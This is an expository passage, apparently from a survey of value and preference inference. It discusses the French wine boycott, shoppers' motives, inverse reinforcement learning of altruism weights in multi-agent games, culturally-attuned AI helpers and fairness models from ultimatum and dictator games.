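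The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. A quarter of a point is about 9% of French wine's usual share, so Ashenfelter and colleagues' results are consistent with a modest fall. They did not test the newspaper model, which produced the 13% and 26% estimates and already allows for holidays and trends. But when Chavis and Leslie applied that model to Californian wine, it implied that the boycott had raised sales by 19%, many times more bottles than French producers lost. They concede that this casts doubt on their analysis. A modest, temporary fall in supermarket sales fits both sets of data, but the 26% peak depends on the newspaper model.

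Import figures do not help much in judging whether people avoided French wine. Imports of French wine in May 2003 were worth 50% more than a year earlier, which Ashenfelter and colleagues treat as evidence against the boycott. But Salon (2003) quoted a source in the wine trade who described intense American demand for the 2000 vintage of Bordeaux at record prices. Such expensive wine could raise the value of imports even if many people were avoiding cheaper bottles.

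Even an accurate figure for total sales would not show how many people acted on their values. Many Americans opposed the war, and some bought French wine to show support for France. If these extra purchases offset the boycott, total sales stay the same even though both groups acted on principle. Ashenfelter and colleagues acknowledge that their result is compatible with large effects in both directions.

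Local politics did not predict where the boycott was strongest. According to Chavis and Leslie, sales over the six months would have been 40% higher without the boycott in San Diego, where George W. Bush won 50% of the vote in 2000; 24% higher in Los Angeles, where he won 41%; and 15.5% higher in Houston, where he won 57%. The most Republican of the three cities therefore showed the smallest effect. Chavis and Leslie set aside their results for Boston because the data were unreliable.

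This is weak evidence that political values made no difference to individuals, because it covers only three cities and the records do not show who stopped buying. Only people who drink French wine can boycott it, and Salon reported that they were concentrated in Democratic cities. A Houston voter who was angry with France but had always drunk beer would not appear in the data. In a February 2004 Gallup poll that Chavis and Leslie cite, 64% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats had an unfavourable opinion of France.

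The boycott's effect also varied with price, which may reflect buyers' motives. Sales of bottles under $8 fell steeply and stayed low for months. Sales of bottles above $26 fell sharply but briefly, and sales of those between $12 and $26 did not fall. Chavis and Leslie suspect that buyers of cheap wine don't much mind which bottle they get, whereas buyers in the middle range choose carefully and drink the wine themselves. People often give expensive wine as a present, so they lose little by switching and may want the recipient to notice the switch. They call these explanations speculative. If these explanations are right, the sales records include both people who acted on their views about France and people who acted on what their hosts might think. The records also show how much a small difference in what buyers give up by switching can affect whether they act on a belief.

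### Customers who agree and customers who object

An analyst needs to know something about individual buyers to separate boycotters from people who buy more in support. *Consuming Values* (Conway and Boxell, 2026) uses records from a payment-card company that cover about 20% of American consumer spending. It examines 116 occasions between 2011 and early 2022 when a company took a public position on a divisive issue such as abortion, gun control or gay rights.

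Conway and Boxell inferred people's views from their donations. More than 30 million cards had been used to give to campaign groups, charities or other non-profits with clear positions. They sorted these organisations into two opposing camps and trained a program to predict a donor's camp from their other purchases and some demographic facts. On donors not used in training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates for the two camps) was 82%, compared with 50% for random guessing. They then applied the program to everyone else and divided them into ten groups, from most to least likely to agree with the company.

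Conway and Boxell then estimated what each company would have sold if it had kept quiet. For each company, they built a comparison from other firms' sales and the company's own sales a year earlier, weighted to track its actual sales over the previous two years. They used daily consumer surveys to measure how many people had heard about each event, and scaled all the effects to a stance that 25% of consumers knew about.

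In the month after a company took such a stance, donors who agreed with the company spent 19% more there and donors who disagreed spent 12% less. The groups of non-donors ranked in the same order, but their spending changed less. Total revenue rose by about 3%. The pattern disappeared when the analysis was repeated with every date moved back a year.

The opposing movements are the important finding for preference inference, because anyone who saw only the 3% would think that customers barely cared. But only a few of the 116 stances reached 25% awareness, and median awareness was 3%. The donors' responses scale down at that level to an increase of about 2% and a decrease of between 1% and 2%.

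The differences between non-donors who agreed and those who disagreed had largely disappeared after about a year, but among donors they were still clear after two years. Temporary anger is therefore unlikely to explain the donors' behaviour, although a habit formed in the first month could last as long as a moral conviction.

Concern for one's social image is a plausible motive for joining a boycott, though Conway and Boxell leave it, among other mechanisms, to future research. For a stance that 25% of consumers knew about, the share of people who had recently talked to someone about the brand rose by 12 percentage points, so many customers had a chance to tell others where they shopped.

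Researchers emphasise different motives. Kaufmann and colleagues describe consumers as mostly consequentialist, meaning that they care about the effects of their purchases. Tobias Hahn and Noël Albert, whose work Esade's *Can individual consumers determine the success of a boycott?* summarises, emphasise "strong reciprocators", who return kindness and punish unfairness even when doing so leaves them worse off overall. These people value punishing the firm for its own sake. They also use boycotts to express anger or display their values, and they put pressure on less committed consumers to join.

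Esade puts the share of people who want to punish at 40–60%. That figure comes from economic experiments with small groups, not surveys of boycotters, so it does not show that half of boycotters want to punish. It does suggest that it is risky to assume every boycotter hopes to change the firm.

### Four reasons to pay a dollar more

Suppose a shopper has always bought brand A. A newspaper reports that A's manufacturer abuses its workers, and from then on she buys brand B, which costs $1 more. At least four explanations fit:

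- Changed taste: the news led her to try B, and she found that she liked it better.
- Influence: she wants to push the firm into treating its workers better.
- Commitment: she thinks it wrong to buy from such a firm, whatever her purchase achieves.
- Image: she wants other people to think well of her.

Each explanation enters her reward function differently. Better taste and other people's approval belong to her own reward, r. The wish to help the workers enters her effective reward, R, through the altruism weight, and with the earlier figures it would be just enough to cover the extra dollar. Commitment also enters R, but through a feature such as whether the seller abuses its staff. An analyst who mistakes commitment for taste will predict that she keeps paying the extra dollar after the abuse has stopped, and a shopping assistant trained on that prediction would keep spending it for her.

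Changing the circumstances can separate the explanations:

| Change | Changed taste | Influence | Commitment | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm reforms | Stays with B | Returns to A | Returns to A | Returns to A once others know of the reform |
| A is free | Takes A, unless B is worth its full price more to her | Takes A if the firm earns nothing from it | Refuses A if her rule forbids using it; takes it if the rule forbids only paying the firm | Refuses A if others can see |
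| The purchase is secret | Buys B | Buys B | Buys B | Buys A |
| The boycott is sure to fail | Buys B | Buys A | Buys B | Buys B |

Making A free is the hardest change to interpret, because the prediction depends on the exact rule she follows and on who bears the cost. Ashenfelter and colleagues repeat a story from a blog reader in Ohio who was about to buy a French wine when a man beside him said, "I wouldn't drink it if it were free!" Taken literally, the remark suggests a rule against drinking French wine at all. But the man said it to a stranger, so he may have wanted to be heard.

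The other three changes give clearer predictions, and a calculation shows how much one of them can add to a purchase record. All the probabilities that follow are illustrative. Start by giving each explanation a probability of 25%. The record shows that she bought B on all ten trips since the news. Suppose the chance of such a record is 50% if her taste has changed, 45% if she seeks influence, 55% if she is committed and 45% if she cares about her image. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the evidence under that explanation, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. For commitment this gives

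0.25 × 0.55 / (0.25 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.45) = 0.28

Ten purchases have raised the probability of commitment from 25% to 28%. The change is small because the purchases are about as likely under either motive, since each can be weak or strong. Someone with a slight preference for B's flavour or a weakly held principle will sometimes go back to A. As with the repeated $10 choice, a longer record would not show why the person chooses B.

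Now suppose she learns that the boycott cannot succeed, perhaps because a ten-year contract prevents the manufacturer from changing conditions at the factory. Let the chance that she returns to A be 80% if she was seeking influence, 10% if she cares about her image, and 5% under each of the other two explanations. The probabilities become:

| Evidence | Changed taste | Influence | Commitment | Image |
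|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Ten purchases of B | 26% | 23% | 28% | 23% |
| Ten purchases of B, then a return to A when the boycott is sure to fail | 5% | 79% | 6% | 10% |
| Ten purchases of B, then B again when the boycott is sure to fail | 32% | 6% | 35% | 27% |

The analyst learns far more from one purchase under the right conditions than from the ten before it. This conclusion does not depend on the exact figures. Even if an influence-seeker has only a 40% chance of returning to A, because she doubts the news or has got used to B, a return raises the probability that the boycotter seeks influence from 23% to 65%.

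If she keeps buying B, the analyst can nearly rule out influence, but the other three explanations remain about equally likely. Observing a purchase she makes in secret would help separate them. Suppose the chance that she buys B in secret is 20% if she cares about her image, 90% if she seeks influence and 95% otherwise. If she does buy B, the probability of image falls to about 7%, with taste at 41% and commitment at 45%. A court might later force the manufacturer to reform, regardless of the contract. If the chance that she then returns to A is 10% for taste, 70% for image, and 80% for influence and for commitment, her return raises the probability of commitment to about 70%.

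These calculations assume that she has a single motive, but people often have several. Suppose B's flavour is worth 40 cents extra to her, the chance of influencing the firm another 40 cents, and looking good to her friends 40 cents more. The total of $1.20 justifies paying the extra dollar. If a test removes either the chance of influence or the benefit to her image, the remaining 80 cents is too little and she returns to A. An analyst who ran only the secrecy test would conclude that she cared about appearances, and one who only told her the boycott was hopeless would conclude that she was trying to change the firm. Each would have mistaken a necessary motive for the only one.

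Varying both the price and whether a shopper's friends can see her choice would measure her concern for the workers separately from her concern for her image. If she will pay up to $1.20 extra to avoid the boycotted brand when her friends can see, and up to 80 cents when they can't, her image accounts for 40 cents. This comparison works only if secrecy changes nothing else. If she expects her example to persuade her friends, she loses some influence when they can't see her, so part of the 40 cents may reflect concern for the workers.

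## Separating a person's own wants from concern for others

In the boycott example, changing the price and the audience would separate the shopper's motives. Recordings of ordinary behaviour seldom contain such changes, but they often show the same person with different companions, such as a cook who works with one partner on Monday and another on Tuesday. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that this can be enough to work out both what people want for themselves and how much they care about each other. They assume that the effective reward of person i is

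R_i = r_i + (λ_i / (n − 1)) × Σ r_k, where the sum runs over everyone in the group except i

Here n is the number of people in the group, r_i is person i's own reward, r_k is another member k's own reward, and λ_i is i's altruism weight. Dividing by n − 1 averages the others' rewards, so λ_i is the weight on that average. For example, if an outcome is worth 3 to a cook and 1 and 5 to her two colleagues, the colleagues' average is 3. Her effective reward is then 4.5 if her λ is 0.5, 3 if it is 0, and 0 if it is −1.

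If everyone's λ is −1, the effective rewards always add up to zero, so people can gain only at each other's expense. If everyone's λ is n − 1, each person's effective reward is the group's total, so they act as a team. The weight applies to the others' own rewards, not their effective rewards. The cook therefore cares whether a colleague gets what he wants for himself, but not whether that colleague is pleased about somebody else's good fortune.

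Averaging other people's gains instead of adding them up makes no difference in a group of two, but it matters a great deal in a large group. The shopper in the boycott example put a weight of 0.1 on each of a million workers' gains, which made joining worth a dollar to her. If the 0.1 applied to the workers' average gain instead, joining would be worth a ten-thousandth of a cent. Before using a λ learned in a small kitchen to predict behaviour elsewhere, an analyst therefore has to decide whether concern grows with the number of people affected.

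### Two explanations for the same favour

Suppose a cook can pass an ingredient to her partner. This costs her 1, because she has to fetch another, and is worth 2 to him. She may also enjoy the act of passing for its own sake (economists call this warm glow), and t stands for how much that is worth to her. In a group of two, passing the ingredient is better for her than keeping it by

−1 + t + 2λ

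If t is zero, she passes more often than not when λ is above 0.5. If λ is zero, she does so when t is above 1. Suppose she passes 73% of the time and β = 1. The Boltzmann formula then implies that t + 2λ = 2, and every pair of values that satisfies this equation fits her behaviour equally well. The table lists four such pairs, with their predictions for a partner who has no use for the ingredient.

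| Explanation | t | λ | Passes to a partner who needs it | Passes to a partner who has no use for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern only | 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Taste only | 2 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Some of each | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| Taste despite hostility | 3 | −0.5 | 73% | 88% |

Recording some shifts in which she works with a partner who has no use for the ingredient would separate the explanations, because concern for him would then give her no reason to pass it. More recordings of the original two cooks would only confirm the 73%.

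This comparison assumes that t is the same with both partners, which may be false because some people enjoy feeling useful. A cook who gets a reward of 2 from passing the ingredient when her partner needs it, and nothing when he doesn't, behaves exactly like one with λ = 1. The analyst can't rule out this kind of personal reward by changing the partner, and therefore has to assume it is absent.

### Earlier estimates from driving

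Researchers working on self-driving cars needed to predict whether a driver would let somebody else in. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) reports that IRL reproduced recorded human driving better when the features included courtesy, meaning that a driver avoids inconveniencing others. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, went further and estimated how much drivers cared about each other. They borrowed a measure from psychology, social value orientation, which expresses this concern as an angle φ:

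R_1 = cos(φ) × r_1 + sin(φ) × r_2

A driver with an angle φ of 0° is selfish. At 45° both drivers count equally, at 90° only the other driver counts, and at −45° the driver wants to do better than the other. For angles between −90° and 90°, dividing the formula by cos(φ) gives the linear model again, with λ = tan(φ).

Schwarting and colleagues used IRL to learn from recordings what drivers want in general. They then predicted a driver's path at many different angles and chose the angle whose prediction came closest to the real path. They tested the method on 92 merges on US Highway 101. Modelling the drivers' reactions to each other, while still assuming that they were selfish, reduced the squared error in predicted positions by about 5% compared with a model that treated each driver separately. Adding a single best angle brought the reduction to 18%, and letting the angle change during the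 merge brought it to 25%.

These results show that a weight on other drivers' rewards helps predict what a driver will do, but they are weaker evidence that the angle measures the driver's character. The method estimates a driver's own rewards before it fits the angle, so any error in those rewards carries over into the angle. Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers around them. But a driver whose lane is ending also has a more urgent need to move over, and if the learned rewards understate that urgency, the fitted angle will make the driver look more competitive. A similar error could explain why a changing angle fits better, although drivers may also become more or less considerate from one moment to the next.

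### Why several groups identify the altruism weight

Villin and Dimitrakakis estimate people's own rewards and altruism weights together. They describe the kitchen as a Markov game, in which several people act at once and their combined actions determine the next situation. In their theoretical analysis, they assume that everyone follows the Boltzmann formula given how the others behave, which is called a quantal response equilibrium. They then examine identifiability, or whether any amount of behaviour could single out one set of rewards.

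With only one group, the own rewards stay ambiguous even if the analyst knows everyone's λ. Suppose the analyst adds 1 to the cook's own reward each time she picks up an onion and subtracts 1 each time she puts one down. Leaving discounting aside, the changes cancel over every trip, so she should behave exactly as before. But the new reward function describes a cook who likes picking up onions and dislikes delivering them. The general form of such a change is

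new r(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here s is the current situation, a is her action, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is the discount factor. The function h assigns an arbitrary number to each situation, and E[h(s′)] is the expected value of h in the next situation.

A second group helps because the next situation depends partly on her partner. Suppose she puts an onion on the counter. A quick partner will have taken it by her next move 90% of the time, and a slow partner 10% of the time. Let h be 1 if the onion has gone and 0 otherwise. With the quick partner, the analyst can add 0.9γ to her reward for putting the onion there without changing what she should do. With the slow partner, the corresponding addition is 0.1γ. Her own reward has to be the same in both kitchens, so the analyst can't make both additions.

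A different h for the slow partner's kitchen might still hide the change, so the result requires the two groups to differ enough. Villin and Dimitrakakis state this as a condition on a matrix that combines the effects of every action in both groups. If there are S possible situations, the matrix must have rank 2S − 1. The equations have 2S unknowns, one for each situation in each group, so this rank leaves only one free. That freedom amounts to adding the same constant to every reward, which changes no choices.

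For a selfish person, two such groups determine her own reward up to a constant. If λ is not zero, her companions' wants also affect what she does, so the analyst must identify those too. The analyst can do this by observing every person in two sufficiently different groups, which also identifies each λ exactly, even if none was known beforehand. In the best case, three cooks who work in pairs are enough, because the three possible pairs give each cook two partners.

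The proof supposes that the analyst has the wrong λ and shows that nothing can hide the mistake. Suppose the cook's true λ is 0.6 and the analyst doubles it to 1.2. Passing the ingredient to a partner who gains 2 now looks too attractive by 1.2. The analyst could try to compensate in three ways:

- Lower her taste for passing by 1.2. This restores the fit with that partner but spoils it with the partner who has no use for the ingredient, where doubling λ made no difference.
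- Halve the partner's gain. But his own behaviour, such as how far he will walk to fetch the ingredient himself, shows how much he wants it.
- Change how much later situations are worth to her, as in the onion example. The rank condition allows only a constant change, whereas the effect of a wrong λ varies between situations.

The proof assumes that the companions' own rewards vary between situations. If nobody else in the kitchen wanted anything, the predicted behaviour would be the same for every λ.

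### The Bayesian method

The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of how people behave, but an analyst has only a limited number of recordings and usually can't check the rank condition. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore developed a method that calculates how plausible different rewards and altruism weights are, given the recordings. Before seeing any data, it treats every λ between −5 and 5 as equally likely and gives a wide range of possible values for β. It then works as follows:

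1. For each group, find the patterns of behaviour that could plausibly have produced the recordings.
2. Propose an own reward function and a λ for every person.
3. Use the Boltzmann formula to calculate how each person would respond to the others if the proposal were true.
4. Measure the gap between these responses and the plausible behaviour, and multiply the proposal's probability by exp(−c × gap). A higher c means that the analyst expects people to follow the formula more closely.
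5. Repeat for every group with the same rewards and weights, since one account of a person has to fit all the groups they work in.

The computer samples many proposals, moving towards those that fit better while adding some randomness. This produces a range of plausible answers instead of a single one.

The two kitchens in the earlier table illustrate the fourth step. Suppose the cook acts purely from concern, so she passes the ingredient 73% of the time to the partner who needs it and 27% of the time to the one who doesn't. The taste-only explanation matches her behaviour in the first kitchen, so its gap there is zero. In the second, it predicts 73% when the actual rate is 27%, a gap of 0.46 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure Villin and Dimitrakakis use. With c = 10, chosen for illustration, the taste-only explanation gets about a hundredth of the weight of an explanation that fits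 both kitchens.

They also tried two alternatives. One keeps the two-step approach but measures the gap by how much a person could gain by behaving differently. The other, a direct method, calculates the equilibrium for each proposal and how likely the recorded actions would be under it. The direct method took about 16 times as long to run as the main method.

### Results in simulated games

Most tests used randomly generated games with three players, 512 situations and five actions. Villin and Dimitrakakis simulated four agents, who could form four different groups of three. Each method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, either from one group or spread equally over all four. For comparison, they adapted two existing multi-agent methods, MAMQL and MAAIRL, to the linear model. They gave both methods the true β but did not extend them to several groups. The table shows the errors in the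 estimated altruism weights, on a scale where random guessing scores 1 on average.

| Method | Error with four groups | Error with one group |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step method, Boltzmann gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Two-step method, possible-gain gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct method | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | not tested | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | not tested | 3.313 |

Using four groups reduced the main method's error in λ by a factor of about 15 and its error in the agents' own rewards by a factor of about 7. The fairest comparison with MAMQL and MAAIRL is in the one-group column, where the main method still did better than both.

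Even an error of 0.024 matters in practice. If random guessing means drawing each λ evenly from the range between −5 and 5, this error corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.6, and an error of 0.352 to a miss of about 2.4. A miss of 0.6 is small for that range, but it could lead us to mistake a selfish cook for one who gives her partner's wants half the weight of her own.

The direct method did well with only one group, although in theory one group leaves the rewards ambiguous. This is probably because its prior assumptions favoured some of the rewards that fit the recordings over others. It also assumed exactly the kind of equilibrium that had generated the recordings. In games with four players it was less reliable, and more recordings made its results worse.

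The four-player tests drew on six agents, which allows 15 groups. Five groups were enough to reduce the ambiguity substantially. With a fixed number of recordings, adding more groups left fewer recordings of each, which offset some of the benefit.

The main method also depended on its prior assumptions. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made its prior for the agents' own rewards very tight or very loose, it recovered both those rewards and λ poorly. With an almost flat prior, its estimates of the agents' own rewards were no better than guesses. It also did badly when the agents behaved almost at random or almost perfectly, because random choices carry little information about what agents want, and always taking the best option doesn't show how much better it is than the others.

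### When "altruism" harms the partner

Villin and Dimitrakakis then used the learned rewards to build a helpful partner. They simulated three chefs, two of whom worked each shift. One wanted to deliver soup, another to cook it, and the third to do both. All three had altruism weights between −0.25 and 0, so they were selfish or slightly hostile and might block each other's way to the pot. The methods received 1,000 recordings, either from a single pair or from all three pairs.

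An AI partner then replaced one chef. It maximised that chef's learned own reward plus λ times the other chef's learned own reward. The experimenters set λ, and the other chef pursued only their own true reward. If the method has separated the rewards correctly, raising λ should make the other chef better off.

When the method learned from recordings of all three pairs, the chef's results differed little from those with an AI partner built on the true rewards, even though the recorded chefs were never kind to each other. The error averaged 0.025 across the altruism settings. It rose to 0.330 with recordings from one pair and to 0.450 with MAMQL. When Villin and Dimitrakakis raised the MAMQL partner's altruism setting, the chef did no better and sometimes did worse.

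If a hostile chef stands in front of the pot to obstruct his colleague, an analyst may wrongly conclude that he enjoys standing there. An AI partner built on this conclusion will try to keep that spot clear for him, even if he really wants soup. The higher the partner's λ, the more soup it will give up to keep it clear.

Imitating behaviour accurately does not prevent this problem. Averaged over all the settings, a program that copied the chefs' recorded behaviour came closer to the ideal partner's actions than the MAMQL partner did. But it had no altruism setting to adjust, and it had the largest error in the chef's results, at 0.548.

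### Assumptions about the people observed

All the behaviour in these tests came from simulated agents acting in equilibrium with each other, as the theory assumes people do. Real cooks get tired, misjudge their partners and learn as they go. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that their measures of the gap may not capture human irrationality.

Their agents also share the same β. If the analyst gets this shared β wrong, everyone's own rewards are scaled by the same factor and λ stays the same. But suppose the analyst is right about the cook's β, while her partner's is only half as high as assumed. His choices are then less consistent than the analyst expects, so the analyst infers that he wants things half as much as he does. To explain why the cook still goes to such trouble for him, the analyst has to double her λ, which makes her look more generous than she is. The same problem of comparing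 people's units affects any machine that adds up rewards across people.

The linear model also assumes that people know each other's own rewards, which Villin and Dimitrakakis consider reasonable for people familiar with one another. But a cook acts on what she believes her partner wants, so her behaviour, like the boycotter's purchases, reveals only the product of her concern and her belief.

People may also judge what others want by what they would want themselves. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, built simulated agents that do this. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then uses what it learned to estimate the others' rewards from what happens to them. In one of their games, five agents can leave a room only if at least three of them pull a lever in the same step. Each of those three loses 1 point, while each agent waiting at the door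 gains 10. Selfish learners never pull the lever. Some of the agents that estimated others' rewards from their own reached the highest possible total of 17 points without seeing anyone else's reward.

All the agents in that game had rewards that followed the same rules, so they could accurately judge others' rewards by their own. Mohamed and colleagues also tested a game in which two of five agents valued apples at 2 each and the rest valued them at 1. An agent with the lower value then underestimates what an apple is worth to the two with the higher value. If its λ is 0.6, an analyst who assumes that the agent knows those two agents' true rewards will infer a λ of 0.3. The experiment did not show how much such mistakes change behaviour, because even agents that could see the true rewards did not leave more apples for the two who valued them most.

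The most important assumption may be that each person has the same λ towards everybody. Most people care more about a friend than about a rival. The theorem relies on comparing a person's behaviour with different partners, so it no longer holds if λ also changes between them. Suppose a cook passes ingredients to one partner but not to another. The second partner may not need them, or the cook may dislike him. An analyst can avoid this confusion by observing the cook with one partner whose needs vary, for example on days when he has enough onions and days when he has none. Even then, no fixed λ can represent someone who minds being worse off than others or who repays kindness.

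### Learning to help from 300 players

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied IRL to the behaviour of real people. They recruited 300 American adults, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play three one-minute rounds of a cooking game. Two cooks worked in adjoining kitchens and scored 10 points for each onion soup they delivered. The onions were close to the stove in the left kitchen but far from it in the right one. The cook on the left could help the other by putting an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this took time away from making their own soup.

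In the first round everyone played on the left. The players did not know that the other cook was a computer program. It called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14.

Oliveira and colleagues extracted 2,958 recordings of players carrying an onion to the bridge or to their own pot. In 476 of them, or 16%, the player gave the onion away. They trained a separate reward function on each ethnic group's recordings, another on only the recordings where players shared, and another on only those where they did not. A small neural network calculated the reward from 18 numbers that described the game. Most gave the cook's direction or position relative to the onions, the bridge and the stove. The rest included whether each cook held an onion, whether there were onions in the pot, and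 whether there was one on the bridge.

The reward functions learned from Latino and White players both gave a high value to onions in the pot. The one learned from Latino players gave more value to an onion on the bridge and to the other cook having an onion. It also favoured sharing more than the White players' function when both were applied, without further training, to six new kitchen layouts, some of which made sharing easier and some harder.

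This shows that IRL can learn to help from human behaviour if the features include the other player. But the features describe what the other cook has, not what they want, so the learned reward is closer to t in the earlier example than to λ. Every player in the first round had a partner who could use an onion, so the data can't show whether they would have stopped sharing with a partner who couldn't.

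### The donation task

Oliveira and colleagues also tested whether the learned rewards carried over to a different kind of problem. A simulated agent with a good income decides at each step whether to keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. It starts with 5 units and the other agent with 2, and both have regular expenses. The agent loses one point of reward whenever its own money runs out.

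To connect the two tasks, the researchers translated "other agent has onion" into "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" into "I have the resource". Every version gave a weight of 1 to having the resource oneself. The version learned from Latino players gave a weight of 0.27 to the other agent having it, while the version learned from White players gave it 0.08. The agent with the 0.27 weight donated more often.

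This result follows largely from the translation, which the researchers did by hand. Once they had matched an onion in another cook's hands to money in another agent's account, the version with the higher weight was likely to donate more. Another translation might have given different numbers. For instance, the original features included "agent has onion", which is at least as close to "I have the resource" as "onions in pot" is.

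The donation task had no human participants, so the result does not show that people who share onions also give away money. Oliveira and colleagues propose checking this with Latino and White participants. They mention an earlier finding that Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If a description can change how people play the same game, behaviour in one kitchen game is a weak basis for predicting donations.

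### Why the players helped

The cooking game did not measure the players' beliefs or intentions. A player may have wanted the other cook to score points, or thought it unfair that the other cook had farther to walk. Others may have felt they should respond to a call for help, or been curious about the bridge. Everyone received $2 for about ten minutes, however many soups they delivered, so sharing an onion lowered their score but not their pay. Oliveira and colleagues note that the difference between the groups might have been larger or smaller if points had been worth money.

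The later rounds show that players' willingness to help could change. In the second round, players moved to the right-hand kitchen. The experimenters randomly paired half of them with a program that put onions on the bridge for them and the other half with one that never did. In the third round, everyone returned to the left-hand kitchen. Players who had received help now shared roughly twice as many onions per soup as in the first round, while the others shared about as many as before.

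Because the assignment was random, the help itself must have caused the increase. Players may have been repaying a kindness, copying a good example, or acting on what they had learned about how hard it was to work on the right. In any case, a λ estimated from the first round would have been too low for half of the players two minutes later. One minute with a helpful partner also made at least as much difference as ethnic group, since Latino players had shared about 1.7 times as many onions as White players in the first round.

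### One reward function for each ethnic group

Oliveira and colleagues propose that AI systems learn the values of the community in which they operate, much as children do. This has an advantage over using one set of values for everyone, because communities differ. But a reward function learned from an ethnic group's average behaviour is a poor predictor of how any particular member behaves. The averages for Latino and White players differed by 0.10 onions per soup, while the standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21 respectively. These figures imply that ethnic group accounts for only about 4% of the variation in sharing, so an assistant would have almost no basis for assuming that a user is less generous because she is White.

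The difference between the groups may also partly reflect gender rather than culture. In the first round, men shared more than women, and this difference was about twice as large as the difference between the ethnic groups. Men made up 48% of the Latino players but only 22% of the White players. The ethnic difference remained statistically significant after Oliveira and colleagues controlled for gender, age and politics. But they trained the reward functions on each group's recordings as a whole, so the "Latino" reward function partly reflects the larger share of men.

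Such differences could also sustain themselves. Players who received help became more helpful, while those who received none stayed the same. If an assistant learned to help less in communities where people had helped less, people there would receive less help and have less reason to change. Their behaviour would then seem to confirm what the assistant had learned, even though the assistant had partly caused it.

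Oliveira and colleagues warn that a system that learns from a community may also learn its prejudices, and suggest monitoring what goes into the system and what it does. They also worry that someone could use such a system to imitate a person's cultural identity and win their trust under false pretences.

A safer approach would be to use group data only as a starting guess and let each person's own behaviour override it. Villin and Dimitrakakis estimate a separate λ for each person, and their method could start from a population average instead of treating all values as equally likely. The estimate would still need to change over time, because people's generosity depends partly on how others have just treated them.

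## Fairness and reciprocity in economic experiments

The linear model gives each person one altruism weight, λ, regardless of how much the other person has or how they have behaved. Economists can check this assumption with simple games in which people pay real money to help or harm a stranger. The players usually interact only once and anonymously, so neither reputation nor the hope of a favour in return can explain what they do.

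In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to another player, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split the money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Self-interested dictators give nothing, and self-interested responders accept any positive amount.

*Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) puts the average gift in dictator games at around 20% of the money. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis puts it at about 28%. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 ultimatum game results from 25 countries. Proposers offered 40% on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. Most subjects were students, and in nearly two thirds of the results they were mainly economics or business students.

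### Rejections in a selfish model

Suppose responders reject half of all offers of $2 out of $10. In a Boltzmann model where only the responder's own money counts, accepting is worth 2 and rejecting is worth 0, so

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β))

This equals one half only when β is zero. The analyst would have to conclude that money does not matter to these people, and would predict that they also reject half of all equal splits, but responders hardly ever reject an equal split.

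The error is harder to see if the analyst pools all the offers. With an average offer of $4 and a rejection rate of 16%, the estimate of β is about 0.41. The model then predicts that responders reject 30% of $2 offers, which looks reasonable. But it also predicts that when the sum is $100, they reject fewer than one in 3,000 offers of $20, because a $20 mistake costs ten times as much as a $2 one. Oosterbeek and colleagues did find fewer rejections when more money was at stake, but the fall was much less steep. Fehr and Charness note that many of the unselfish patterns in these games persist at stakes of up to $10,000.

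### Being ahead and being behind

Adding a constant weight λ on the other person's payoff does not solve the problem. Accepting $2 out of $10 is worth 2 + 8λ to the responder, so one who rejects it must have a λ below −0.25. A dictator who gives up a dollar so that a stranger gets a dollar must have a λ above 1. Yet the same people often pay to help in one game and pay to harm in another. Fehr and Charness make this objection to social value orientation, the measure Schwarting and colleagues used for drivers, because it treats a person as either kind or envious.

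Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike inequality between themselves and others. For two players, with x_i for a person's own payoff and x_j for the other player's, the effective reward is

R_i = x_i − α × max(x_j − x_i, 0) − b × max(x_i − x_j, 0)

Here α measures how much the person minds being behind, and b how much they mind being ahead. (Fehr and Schmidt write β for b, but β already stands for reliability in the Boltzmann model.) Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that b lies between 0 and 1. At b = 1, a person would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead.

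A responder who accepts $2 out of $10 ends up $6 behind the proposer, so accepting is worth 2 − 6α. Rejecting is worth 0 because both players get nothing. The responder therefore rejects the offer if α is above 1/3. Fehr and Schmidt chose a spread of α values to match earlier ultimatum experiments: 30% of people at 0, 30% at 0.5, 30% at 1 and 10% at 4. The table shows what these values imply for different offers.

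| Offer out of $10 | Value of accepting | Rejects if α is above | Share who reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 − 8α | 0.125 | 70% |
| $2 | 2 − 6α | 0.33 | 70% |
| $3 | 3 − 4α | 0.75 | 40% |
| $4 | 4 − 2α | 2 | 10% |
| $5 | 5 | never | 0% |

These rejection rates also affect what we can infer about proposers. Suppose a proposer is entirely selfish, knows these rates and can offer only whole dollars. Offering $4 leaves $6 with a 90% chance of acceptance, for an expected $5.40. That is more than the $5 from an equal split or the $4.20 from offering $3. So a selfish proposer would offer 40%, which is what proposers offer on average. An analyst who reads this proposer's offer as generosity mistakes fear of rejection for concern for the responder. Dictators probably give less because recipients cannot reject what they give.

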